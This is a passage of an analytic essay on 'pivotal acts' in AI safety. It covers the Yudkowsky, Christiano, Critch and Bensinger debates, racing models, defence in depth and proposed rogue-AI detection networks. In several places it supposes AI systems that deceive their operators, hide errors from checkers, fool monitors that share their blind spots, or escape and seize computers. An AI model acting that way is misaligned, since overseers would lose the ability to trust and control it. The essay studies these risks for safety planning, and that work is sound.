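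The ambitious alternative is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, then act on the result. One defender of MIRI's plan expected people to need decades of experience with working AGI before they could do this safely, since early systems will have faults and a mistake would be permanent. They also thought humanity would have at least a 10 percent chance of surviving and flourishing if it knew how to align an AI at the strawberry level.

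Limited alignment is also more fragile, as this defender admitted, because it depends on the operators picking exactly the right tasks and procedures. Preventing hostile superintelligence may be a poor choice of task because it raises far more questions than the strawberry task about what damage is acceptable, such as whether the AI may falsify a scientist's results or cut off a city's electricity to shut down a data centre. Someone has to answer these questions for the AI, and that brings many human values back in.

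A critic preferred to work out the theory of CEV and publish it before anyone builds AGI, so that whoever builds it first will know what to do. He did not trust flawed people to direct a superintelligence for years without making a terrible mistake. The defender replied that a limited act leaves this option open, because people can use the theory immediately if it is finished quickly and will still be alive if it takes longer. This is a good reply as long as the operators can wait.

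### Why a weak AI may not be enough

All the proposed acts that use AI face the same trade-off between power and safety. An AI too weak to hurt anyone is safe whatever its goals, but once it is strong enough to change the world's course, its safety depends on its goals and design. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its designers' precautions keep working.

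Yudkowsky claims that there is no weak pivotal act, one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, so the AI must contribute something that people could not have worked out themselves. He expects that ability to carry over to other purposes, just as he says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

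Some people answer that AI will improve gradually and that moderately strong systems will fill the gap between weak and lethal ones. But if an AI needs less ability to kill everyone than to end the danger, even gradual progress will reach the lethal level first. The optimists need an example of something an AI could do below that level that would be enough to end the danger.

One proposal is to confine an AI that can do as much work as ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's ability would do in twenty years, and have it write a textbook on alignment for human experts to check. This relies on the AI being clever enough to write the book but not clever enough to hide a fatal error in it. Nobody knows whether such a range of ability exists. The book also would not stop careless developers by itself, so somebody would still have to use it in time.

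In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano rejects the assumption that a single system must do everything needed to manage AI risk. Aligned AI can help by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the danger, and using up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He expects such help well before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He also argues that before any AI can overpower people with molecular machines, slightly weaker ones will either have already transformed research or have killed everyone by more mundane means.

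But the same help also speeds up the development of dangerous AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers working without AI would need ten years to build a lethal system and fifteen to learn how to align it. If AI doubles the speed of both, they need five years and seven and a half, so they still learn alignment too late. They learn it in time only if AI speeds up alignment research more than one and a half times as much as it speeds up work on the lethal system. Christiano grants that AI assistance does not eliminate the problem, but he claims it undermines the story in which AI improves itself until it is lethal before it has been of any use.

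Part of his forecast has held up well. He predicted that early powerful systems would learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, with many people involved at first. By 2026 developers were training models in much this way and using them heavily in their own research. It is less clear whether this favours alignment, because a computer can automatically test whether a program runs but not whether a new idea will keep a superintelligence under control. Some safety work, such as spotting when another model has cheated on a task, does suit this kind of training.

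Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether people could check the AI's work. Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee everything an AI's plan will do, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. Christiano replies that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. I expect both are right about different tasks. Experts can check a proof line by line, but they could not list everything that self-copying machines might do once released. This favours using AI for research over using it for a dramatic intervention, though much alignment research is harder to check than a proof.

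### A government may seize the project

Even if the AI worked perfectly, its owners would still have a political problem. One participant in a discussion with Yudkowsky asked whether a team that disabled the world's GPUs would need a major government's backing. Without that backing, he expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team, confiscate its AI and force the AI to serve other goals.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was a further problem. He thought it looked much less impossible than alignment but did not know how to solve it. He could not see the present owners of the large AI companies, or their governments, knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act. The most he could picture was Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, forming a closed team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough, because it would face enormous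 pressure for having destroyed other countries' property, and any major power would be tempted to take the AI for itself.

Somebody suggested that few countries would threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth. This might well work, but the designers would then also have to align the AI to deter or defeat governments, a much more dangerous task than putting strawberries on a plate.

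Government promises may not help much. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #132 Part 2*, cites the US government's treatment of the chipmaker Intel as evidence that it can suddenly break norms and take things, whatever it has agreed to. He asks why anyone would trust any government not to nationalise a project when AGI is advancing fast. A government could also seize the project before the act. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly and how forcefully governments would respond. In Christiano's view, they would correctly see a company with that much power as a threat to their existence, even if it promised to use the power only to restrict computers.

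### The respite could be short

The people in charge may also run out of time for reasons that have nothing to do with rival projects. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* makes this case with a deliberately generous scenario. (Its author first called it "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time", and changed the title after a commenter objected that an act which does not buy ample time is not pivotal.)

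A group of people enhance their own intelligence in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They then build a limited AI that copies them into computers, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes the threat from all other projects. A majority of the group can vote to launch a "sovereign" AI that will act on its own permanently. A majority can also vote to take away members' votes if an enhancement has gone wrong.

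The newest and cleverest members then discover that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The other members may take away their votes if they find out. If enhancement continues, a still cleverer generation will replace them as the leading minds. Either way they lose their say over the sovereign AI, so they have a reason to hurry the launch. With a quarter of the votes, they need to persuade just over a third of the other members, and they are probably the best persuaders in the group. They might argue that waiting is dangerous because enhancement can change people's values, as it has changed theirs.

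Hurrying is risky because the goal they give the sovereign AI might contain a flaw that nobody has found. Building an AI that reliably pursues a goal takes a different skill from seeing what is wrong with the goal. Parliamentarian CEV, a published version of CEV, turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. The flaw went unnoticed for years, although the proposal was fairly well known. Yudkowsky added a description of the flaw to his page on CEV in 2023.

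One invented scenario can't tell us how likely this is. A different voting rule might prevent it, such as one that requires near-unanimity or forbids any launch for the first thousand years of the copies' time. But the pressure does not depend on brain copies or secret changes of values. The post also describes an ordinary population that controls a limited AI and needs a two-thirds vote to launch a sovereign one. If the side that now has two-thirds shrinks every year, its members have a reason to launch while they still can, even if they would all have preferred more time to think.

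## What planning a decisive act does to rivals, staff and trust

Critch's objection applies years before anybody has an AI strong enough to carry out one of the proposed acts, while the other difficulties mostly arise after that point. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he argues that an institution does harm merely by planning to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project, even if it never gets the chance. If he is right, supporters of such a plan can't defend it just by showing that the act would probably work. They must also account for the harm the plan does in the meantime, including in all the futures where nobody carries it out.

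### Living with the plan

Critch objects only to plans that use force, which he defines as violating, or threatening to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication. For example, a company might hack its competitors and destroy their data, release tiny robots that wreck their hardware, or run automated media campaigns to get them shut down legally. It might also demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to shut down "or else". These acts count as force even if nobody is hurt. His objection would not apply to enhancing human intelligence, unless the people doing it also planned to coerce their rivals.

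A company planning a decisive act needs staff who support or at least tolerate the plan. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and to be bad at working with them in good faith, which makes others less willing to cooperate. He also expects the distrust to spread inside the company. A few friends can feel united against the world, but a large staff cannot all know one another, and people keep leaving for competitors or arriving from them. Colleagues may suspect that a new employee who doubts the plan will betray it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive may worry about employees who are willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good, because they might do the same to their own company and leave with a thumb drive to try deploying an AGI against it.

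If the company obtains a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. That is the worst time to hurry, because they will have had little chance to check whether the AI is aligned.

Departing employees also carry news of the plan to rivals. Critch expects rivals to fear for their own safety as well as their property, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong and injure them. They will also want to win the race themselves, to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about alignment. Rivals who feel desperate will take more risks. Even jokes about forceful action can do some of this damage, because outsiders can't always tell them from serious proposals. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI companies to shut down the others by force, and many more who joked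 about melting the chip factories.

These are all predictions, and Critch names no institution that adopted such a plan and suffered for it. Armies keep large staffs together while planning attacks on other countries, so internal distrust is not inevitable, but armies are backed by military law and state authority, which companies lack. The prediction about rivals seems stronger, because it requires only that rivals believe the plan is real and don't want to be its targets.

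### Who should hold the off switch

Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or a country was developing one recklessly. His example of a suitable tool is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which he much prefers to explosives or brainwashing campaigns. But he doesn't want AGI developers planning to build it. Having an AGI carry out or even design such an attack adds to the danger, because the AGI might be deceiving its operators. The developer's intention would also frighten its competitors long before then.

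Yudkowsky replied that the emergency tool "sounds obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to start with something easier and get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had already pointed out that governments had not banned this research, even though they had plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, and there was no giant economic incentive to continue it. Wentworth thought Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral plan without comparing them to the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. He also thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of carrying one out by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for other people's reactions. After another year he partly backed down because governments had moved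 marginally closer to stopping AI capabilities work, though he still didn't expect a ban.

The tool could still do harm under public ownership. Critch's follow-up essay describes a network of such devices guarding against rogue AI. An engineer who commented on the essay thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be a missile with a small explosion, so a false alarm would launch a missile, possibly into Russia or China. The engineer suggested that people review every alarm before the system acts. States would probably also have to agree in advance on who could fire the weapon and where. Public ownership would take this decision away from the AGI company, but governments would still have to trust one another.

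One commenter proposed a compromise in which a developer would build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and shut down other projects itself only if the governments failed to act. The commenter admitted that this could easily turn into the unilateral plan, because somebody has to decide when the governments have had enough time. If the developer decides, its rivals have almost as much to fear as before.

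### When several developers could each go ahead

Another commenter agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was a bad idea, but thought that good people who happened to be able to perform one should do it. These people would compare the risk that their own AI was misaligned with the risk that somebody else would build a misaligned one while they waited. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in this comparison.

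*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can act too often even when every member is unbiased and cares only about the common good. Suppose an act would do harm, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five actors and *p* at 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent. The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win.

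Fear of a rival's project can lead a well-meaning person to start one, as it did with the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to judge whether his disclosure was a mistake.

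A rational actor can correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone, by considering what it would imply if nobody else favoured the act. Suppose five developers each independently judge an act correctly 90 percent of the time, and the act is as likely to be good as bad. If only one favours it, that developer is 729 times likelier to be wrong than the other four are. A developer who cannot learn the others' opinions should still require a larger margin of benefit before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents are not subject to the curse merely because they are agents.

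The calculation depends heavily on whether developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so they may make the same mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, five developers would be no more likely to act wrongly than one, and four dissenting opinions would carry no more weight than a single one. Yudkowsky expects one leader at first and several followers later, so the curse would be weakest at the start and grow as more developers gained the ability to act. A developer might also claim to know something the others don't, which could be true, but an overconfident developer will make the same claim.

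Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks actors to become less willing to act alone until the group no longer acts too often. They could share information, adjust their own estimates as described above, or defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote of everyone able to act. But such a vote can be skewed, because people who thought the act was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to do it. If the only companies able to disable the world's AI hardware were those that had spent years planning to, a vote among them would be weak evidence about whether they should.

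The principle also fits some historical cases poorly. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. Their explanation is that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that societies may once have been so deferential that a little excess boldness helped. Neither side has counted the cases, and a record made up mostly of leaks and inventions is a poor guide anyway to acts that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

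The same formula applies to agreements that need unanimous consent. If a treaty needs five countries' consent and each wrongly judges it harmful with probability 10 percent, the chance that at least one will block a good treaty is 41 percent. People who reject unilateral acts because of the curse should therefore be equally worried about plans that give every participant a veto.

### Racing with less care

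*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the kind of racing that Critch fears. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

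In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero at full safety.

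Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
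| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the probability of disaster in every case. This supports Critch if a plan to attack rivals raises enmity, which it probably would, because a company that expects the winner to destroy its hardware has more to lose from coming second. But the effect depends on how hostile the race already is. One commenter on Critch's essay thought developers already had so many reasons to race that a pivotal act plan would add little. With five teams and no information, raising *e* from 0.9 to 1 increases the probability of disaster only from 78 to 80 percent.

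In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance about capabilities is always the safest condition. This is a problem for Critch's proposal that developers show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, because rivals would probably hear about them. Critch could answer that the outsiders would bring in regulation, which the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements between teams need.

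The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that capabilities are independent, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that each team chooses once, without adjusting to what its rivals do. It also leaves out teams that would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. Most importantly, it assumes that the first AI decides everything. Advocates of pivotal acts often expect something close to this, so the model is a fairly good test of their plan on their own terms. People who think second place will still be worth having should expect a milder race.

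Enmity between developers could also fall. The commenter who wanted good people to act when they had the chance argued that such people needn't race one another, since each should be equally happy for another to succeed first. Another commenter suggested a contract under which developers would stop work at the request of whoever built the first AI, in return for good treatment afterwards. The winner would then need force only against those who refused to sign. This could work if the signatories believed the promise, but a company known to be building weapons against its competitors would have trouble convincing them.

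A further objection is that the plan hardly matters, because a company with an aligned AGI could ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk the company out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals could foresee this, so they would ignore the company's earlier intentions. But they would have to trust both the AGI and its owners, which is what competitors are least likely to do. The objection also doesn't address the plan's effects on hiring and suspicion in the years before the AGI exists. If the objection is right, a company's promise never to attempt a pivotal act would also be worth very little.

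### Bensinger's case for planning openly

In the discussion of the follow-up essay, Bensinger replied to Critch by first separating two meanings of "safer". A project can be less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, or it can make a catastrophe from any source less likely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration restricted testing. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could cause, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious AGI project that renounces pivotal acts may be safer in itself but leave the world in greater danger from everyone else.

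He favours sane, non-adversarial ways to slow AI progress across the field, but he worries about extra delay for a careful project once it is building and deploying an AGI. He expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without that delay, and he thinks an AGI will destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless something decisive prevents it. More steps could make the project too late, or make it cut corners to catch up. For similar reasons, he does not insist on a process that involves many institutions. Every added participant can slow the work, and flaws can be harder to see in a complicated plan.

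Bensinger also thinks that treating pivotal acts as villainous prevents people from preparing for them. He thinks someone who sees a 10 percent chance that a pivotal act will be necessary should promote slower, shared alternatives and also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts. Otherwise the people who believe an act is necessary will keep quiet, and if they turn out to be right, somebody will have to improvise.

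Bensinger and Critch therefore fear the same rashness but blame different causes. Critch thinks that people who have spent years planning an act will be too eager to carry it out, while Bensinger thinks that people who have not planned one will do it badly. Both could be right, because Critch's essay is mainly about companies and Bensinger's complaint is mainly about discussion. Researchers can publicly examine how an act might fail without any AI company hiring staff to perform it.

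Another participant warned that if many AI safety researchers openly advocated pivotal acts, decision-makers would be less willing to trust them or cooperate with them. Kulveit doubted Bensinger's account of which ideas were stigmatized. He thought the wider world might well view many pivotal-act proposals with suspicion, but that people on LessWrong dismissed gentle steering as unworkable. Bensinger offered to publicly encourage people to take shared processes seriously, even though he saw only a 2 to 5 percent chance that, if the future is saved, such processes will be what saves it. In return, he hoped that Critch, Kulveit and others would do the same for pivotal acts.

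Kulveit also suggested that very pessimistic people like pivotal acts because such acts increase variance, and a wild gamble looks attractive if you are almost sure to lose. Bensinger rejected this description. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, because he thinks a good outcome requires getting many particular things right. This is a good reason to study candidate acts carefully. But outsiders can't distinguish a key from a gamble until somebody describes the act and shows why it would work, and the actor who most overestimates an act will be just as confident as one who has judged it correctly.

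### When planning would pay

Much of the disagreement is about how often a decisive act is needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning one adds 20 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival when one is needed, and subtracts 5 points when one isn't, through distrust and racing. If *q* is the probability that an act is needed, planning helps when 20*q* is greater than 5(1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above 20 percent. At 10 percent, the figure in Bensinger's example, planning would reduce the chance of survival by 2.5 points. At 60 percent, it would increase it by 10.

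Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal acts have only a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger thinks that a "large majority" of humanity's hope lies in somebody carrying one out. Neither claim is quite an estimate of *q*, though if they were, they would fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. *q* could be well above Kulveit's figure, because an act might be needed but fail or never be attempted. Bensinger is describing the share of hopeful futures that involve such an act, which could be large even if the overall chance of survival is very small. That share could also include futures in which an act saved the world but something else would have saved it anyway.

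The size of the harm from planning is just as uncertain, and pessimists have less to lose. Someone who thinks humanity has only a 2 percent chance of surviving without a decisive act can't lose more than 2 percentage points in the futures where no act is needed. If planning still adds 20 points where one is needed, the break-even probability falls to about 9 percent. But pessimism may also shrink the benefit. Wentworth's "multiple orders of magnitude" could mean an improvement from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, a hundredfold increase that adds less than one point.

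Different kinds of planning should have different break-even probabilities. A company that recruits people to disable its competitors' computers would provoke much more fear than researchers writing about whether anyone should ever do so. If the research added 10 points where an act was needed and subtracted 1 point elsewhere, it would be worthwhile if the probability that an act was needed exceeded about 9 percent. Someone who put that probability at 10 percent could then support Bensinger's open discussion and still agree with Critch that no AI company should adopt the plan.

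## How small measures could add up to lasting safety

People who reject a decisive act still have to explain how the danger ends. Raemon's LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (June 2022) defended the strict definition of a pivotal act. Kulveit replied that people would think more clearly about AI risk if they stopped using the term. One participant was willing to drop the term but wanted to keep the question behind it. This participant argued that many plans sound helpful but wouldn't get humanity out of the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them together. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies, but disputed the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up.

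### How fast the yearly risk must fall

The risk comes back every year because, as a commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* pointed out, every later AGI must also be safe or be stopped. If the risk stays at 2 percent a year, humanity has a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty years and a 13 percent chance of surviving a hundred. If it starts at 2 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 percent.

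There is a simple rule behind the second figure. When the risk starts at *p* and falls by a fraction *d* each year, all the yearly risks together add up to *p*/*d*, and the chance of surviving them is roughly e^(−*p*/*d*) as long as *p* is small. Here *p*/*d* is 0.02/0.1, or 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is 0.82. Doubling the pace of improvement therefore does about as much good as halving the risk at the start. The exact chances of surviving for all time are:

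| Risk in the first year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 78% |
| 20% | 1% | 12% | 35% |

The bottom row is closest to what the pessimists expect. If humanity has only a few years, as Bensinger estimates, cutting the risk by a tenth each year is far too slow. Even if a 20 percent annual risk halved every year, humanity would have only a 65 percent chance of lasting safety.

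The improvement also has to continue. If the annual risk started at 2 percent, fell by a tenth each year for twenty years and then stopped falling, it would level off at about 0.24 percent. At that level, humanity's chance of having survived would still halve roughly every 285 years.

Arbital criticizes strained grant proposals because one input into a large pool rarely changes the outcome. The same objection applies to any single gradual measure. For example, a measure that cuts a yearly risk of 2 percent by a hundredth, to 1.98 percent, raises the chance of surviving fifty years from 36.4 to 36.8 percent.

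The objection doesn't show that the pool as a whole is useless, because about ten such measures together would cut the risk by a tenth. But for gradual steering to keep cutting the risk by a tenth a year, somebody has to find about ten new measures of this size every year while the old ones keep working. Christiano and Kulveit give different accounts of where the new measures would come from.

### What aligned AI could contribute

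Christiano expects AI itself to supply much of the improvement, through the three channels he lists in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

Aligned systems could advance alignment research by suggesting ideas, finding problems in them and proposing changes. Developers could check these suggestions by training other systems to find convincing objections to them. Christiano thinks this avoids relying on the AIs' good intentions, because training would select for systems that win the argument. Using AI for alignment research helps only if alignment gains more from AI than the development of dangerous systems does, and nobody can yet be sure that it will.

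Aligned AI could also demonstrate the danger. Christiano thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI might behave well only to deceive the people checking it, and a clear enough demonstration could persuade governments to restrict the most dangerous work. But he doubts there will be a strong consensus before AI poses a meaningful existential risk every year, and he thinks the world might well do something useless even if there is one. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and COVID-19 then made him less confident.

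One commenter drew a more hopeful lesson from the pandemic. Early government responses ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, so a bad response can't have been inevitable. Another commenter objected that COVID-19 was an easier problem than AI, because some countries had already dealt with SARS, good masks were cheap, and a virus doesn't fight back intelligently. The first replied that the pandemic had never really threatened states, whereas AI might clearly do so, and governments could take that more seriously. This could be true, but demonstration is the least dependable of the three channels, because even a perfect demonstration only changes what officials believe, and they still have to act sensibly.

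The third channel is using up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need to grow. A misaligned AI that escaped today could look for paid work online, break into badly protected computers, and use the money and machines to run more copies of itself. If aligned systems were already doing that work and had secured most of those computers, it would find much less to take. Aligned AI could also improve the equipment of armies and police forces so that a rogue system would have no great advantage over them. It could also help countries negotiate and enforce limits on destructive technologies. This fits gradual steering well because the benefit comes in small pieces, such as each secured server that a hostile AI can no longer use.

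However, people will not let aligned systems use up all of it. A commenter on Christiano's post thought people might refuse to let even an aligned AGI secure their nuclear weapons or improve itself, while an escaped AGI would presumably do whatever it could. Some defences would also break laws or cause damage. If the only protection against self-copying machines were other self-copying machines that spread through nature, crossed borders and harmed wildlife, people might not be willing to release them. Other opportunities, such as removing all the oxygen from the air, would not interest anyone with human goals.

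The commenter has found a real gap. Aligned AI can easily compete for ordinary jobs and computers, but much of what would make a hostile AI lethal lies in areas that law-abiding people don't want their own AI to enter. The remaining danger depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence.

### Forces that keep pushing

Kulveit suggests choosing a direction the world ought to move in, then looking for incentives that could pull it that way. These forces include profit, culture and technical usefulness. The next step is to ask who or what can exert each force, which might be a single engineer, a professional culture or even a piece of mathematics. Each combination is a possible measure, and people can compare these measures and choose the best.

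For example, a theory that explained why certain training methods produce deceptive models might spread without any law requiring it. Engineers would use it to avoid building products that didn't work, and their competitors would copy them. An idea that spreads this way is better suited to lasting safety than a one-off campaign, because it can keep reducing the risk after its inventor has moved on.

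Kulveit thinks it more likely than not that, as AI becomes more powerful, developers will increasingly want parts of alignment for their own reasons. Aligned systems perform better, and the tools for aligning them may help in designing competitive products. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly argued that no company could deploy an AI to run a power grid if the AI kept doing unsafe things. Kulveit also thinks such forces could become strong enough without any event that people would recognise as important at the time. He does not claim that commercial incentives are sufficient for safety.

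Profit alone probably won't lead companies to solve alignment. Christiano expects them to be able to build valuable AI products without solving it, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. Customers complain about faults they can see, but they won't see any in a deceptive AI, so the company that sells it loses no business. Companies therefore have a strong financial incentive to make their products reliable in everyday use, but a much weaker one to prevent failures that could kill everyone. Most of the pressure to prevent those failures would have to come from culture or law.

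According to Kulveit, the strict definition of a pivotal act makes people overlook measures such as a process with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If the process were applied each year to the developers not yet persuaded, it would persuade 16 percent of them a year on average. After ten years, about 17 percent of the original developers, or three or four out of twenty, would still not be taking safety seriously.

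Reducing the number of careless developers to three or four would greatly reduce the risk if each one added only a little to it. It would help much less if any one of them could destroy the world. A steering force that works on most developers therefore needs to be combined with some way to contain the failures of the rest.

### Layers that fail separately

Kulveit uses nuclear power as an example. He says engineers make a reactor safe by intervening at a large fraction of the places where something could go wrong and adding layers of defence that stop a failure from spreading, rather than by making one strong intervention at one point. The nuclear industry calls this defence in depth. According to *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016), the idea comes from the trench warfare of the First World War. Regulators applied it to reactors in the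 1950s, and the US Atomic Energy Commission set it out in a 1957 report on major accidents.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the ultimate purpose of defense in depth is "to compensate for uncertainty", including uncertainty from having little experience operating a new technology. That makes it attractive for AI safety, where nobody knows which methods will still work on much more capable systems. A developer that can't prove any one safeguard reliable can at least avoid relying on just one.

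Suppose a developer trains its AI to have good goals, monitors what the AI does, and secures its computers so that the AI can't copy itself elsewhere. If each of these three safeguards stops 90 percent of failures and they work independently, only 0.1 percent of failures get through all three. But if the safeguards always miss the same failures, 10 percent get through, as many as with one safeguard.

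Most real systems would fall between these figures, though probably not in the middle. Suppose each layer still stops 90 percent of failures overall, but in 2 percent of cases a single flaw defeats all three at once. Slightly over 2 percent of failures will get through, about twenty times as many as with independent layers. Adding more layers can't bring the figure below 2 percent if the same flaw defeats them too. The developer would do better to look for a safeguard that works in a completely different way.

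AI safeguards seem quite likely to share flaws. A system that can tell when people are testing it may use that ability both to pass its training checks and to fool its monitors. If the monitors are copies of the system they watch, they may share its blind spots or goals. A company in a hurry may neglect all its safeguards at once. Unlike a faulty pump in a power station, a hostile AI would also study the safeguards and look for the weakest point. Defenders would therefore have to strengthen many layers to gain a little safety.

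Kulveit accepts that heroic acts can work. He says armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down safely. But he claims that most of the safety in complex systems comes from other kinds of intervention, and that AI will be no exception. Bensinger replied that such a rule doesn't help people recognize exceptions, and that those who rely on it too heavily will die. He is right that a general rule can't settle whether AI is an exception. Still, someone new to reactors would be wise to start with layers of ordinary safety measures, and to plan a police raid only after finding those measures inadequate.

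### One large change made by many institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch uses an "AI immune system" as an example of a large change that doesn't require a single act. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own jurisdictions.

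He expects the process to be safer because it can happen piece by piece, and he thinks it would be easier in that it would cause less alarm. He admits that it would involve "a ton of coordination problems" and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would make the world safe, because the idea needs many more details and improvements before it could.

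Yudkowsky asked for details of Critch's proposal, including whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten every system so that nobody could hack it, even through faults in the chips. He asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters and how it would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what it would do to countries that refused, and whether it would send drones to kill political leaders who objected. He said he had chosen burning all GPUs as his own example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

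These are fair questions, and Critch doesn't answer them in his essay. A network that left out one large country would leave an obvious place to build a dangerous AI, so somebody would have to persuade or force that country to join. But Yudkowsky's own example has the same problem, since using machines to destroy the world's GPUs would mean overriding every country that refused. Dividing the work among many institutions at least gives most countries a chance to consent, though somebody would still have to deal with those that don't.

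An engineer argued that nobody needs superhuman help to build a computer that is practically impossible to hack. It can run fixed software from read-only memory, with no browser and very few inputs, so an attacker can control almost nothing. A system that monitors for rogue AI can't be that simple, because it has to read whatever the AI sends.

The engineer proposed spreading the inspection over a cluster of machines that can send only alerts, in one fixed format, to a central computer not connected to the public internet. Each machine would also report to the central computer about a hundred times a second, so a crash would be noticed immediately. Detection was the harder part, because the engineer was not convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" meaningfully describes anything a machine could look for.

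Another participant argued that a detector sensitive enough to catch a careful rogue AI would also shut down ordinary computers. A more precise detector might avoid this problem, but its designers would have to get it right the first time and never update it, or update it regularly and risk an attacker corrupting the updates. Even a detector with a one-in-a-million daily chance of wrongly flagging each device would raise an average of 10,000 false alarms a day across ten billion devices, and people would have to review them before firing a pulse.

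Bensinger also objects to complicated plans more generally, because extra steps hide flaws and add ways to fail. If a plan has ten necessary, independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 35 percent chance. He treats this as a drawback to weigh against the benefits, and says he would choose a process if it turned out to be the most likely route to success.

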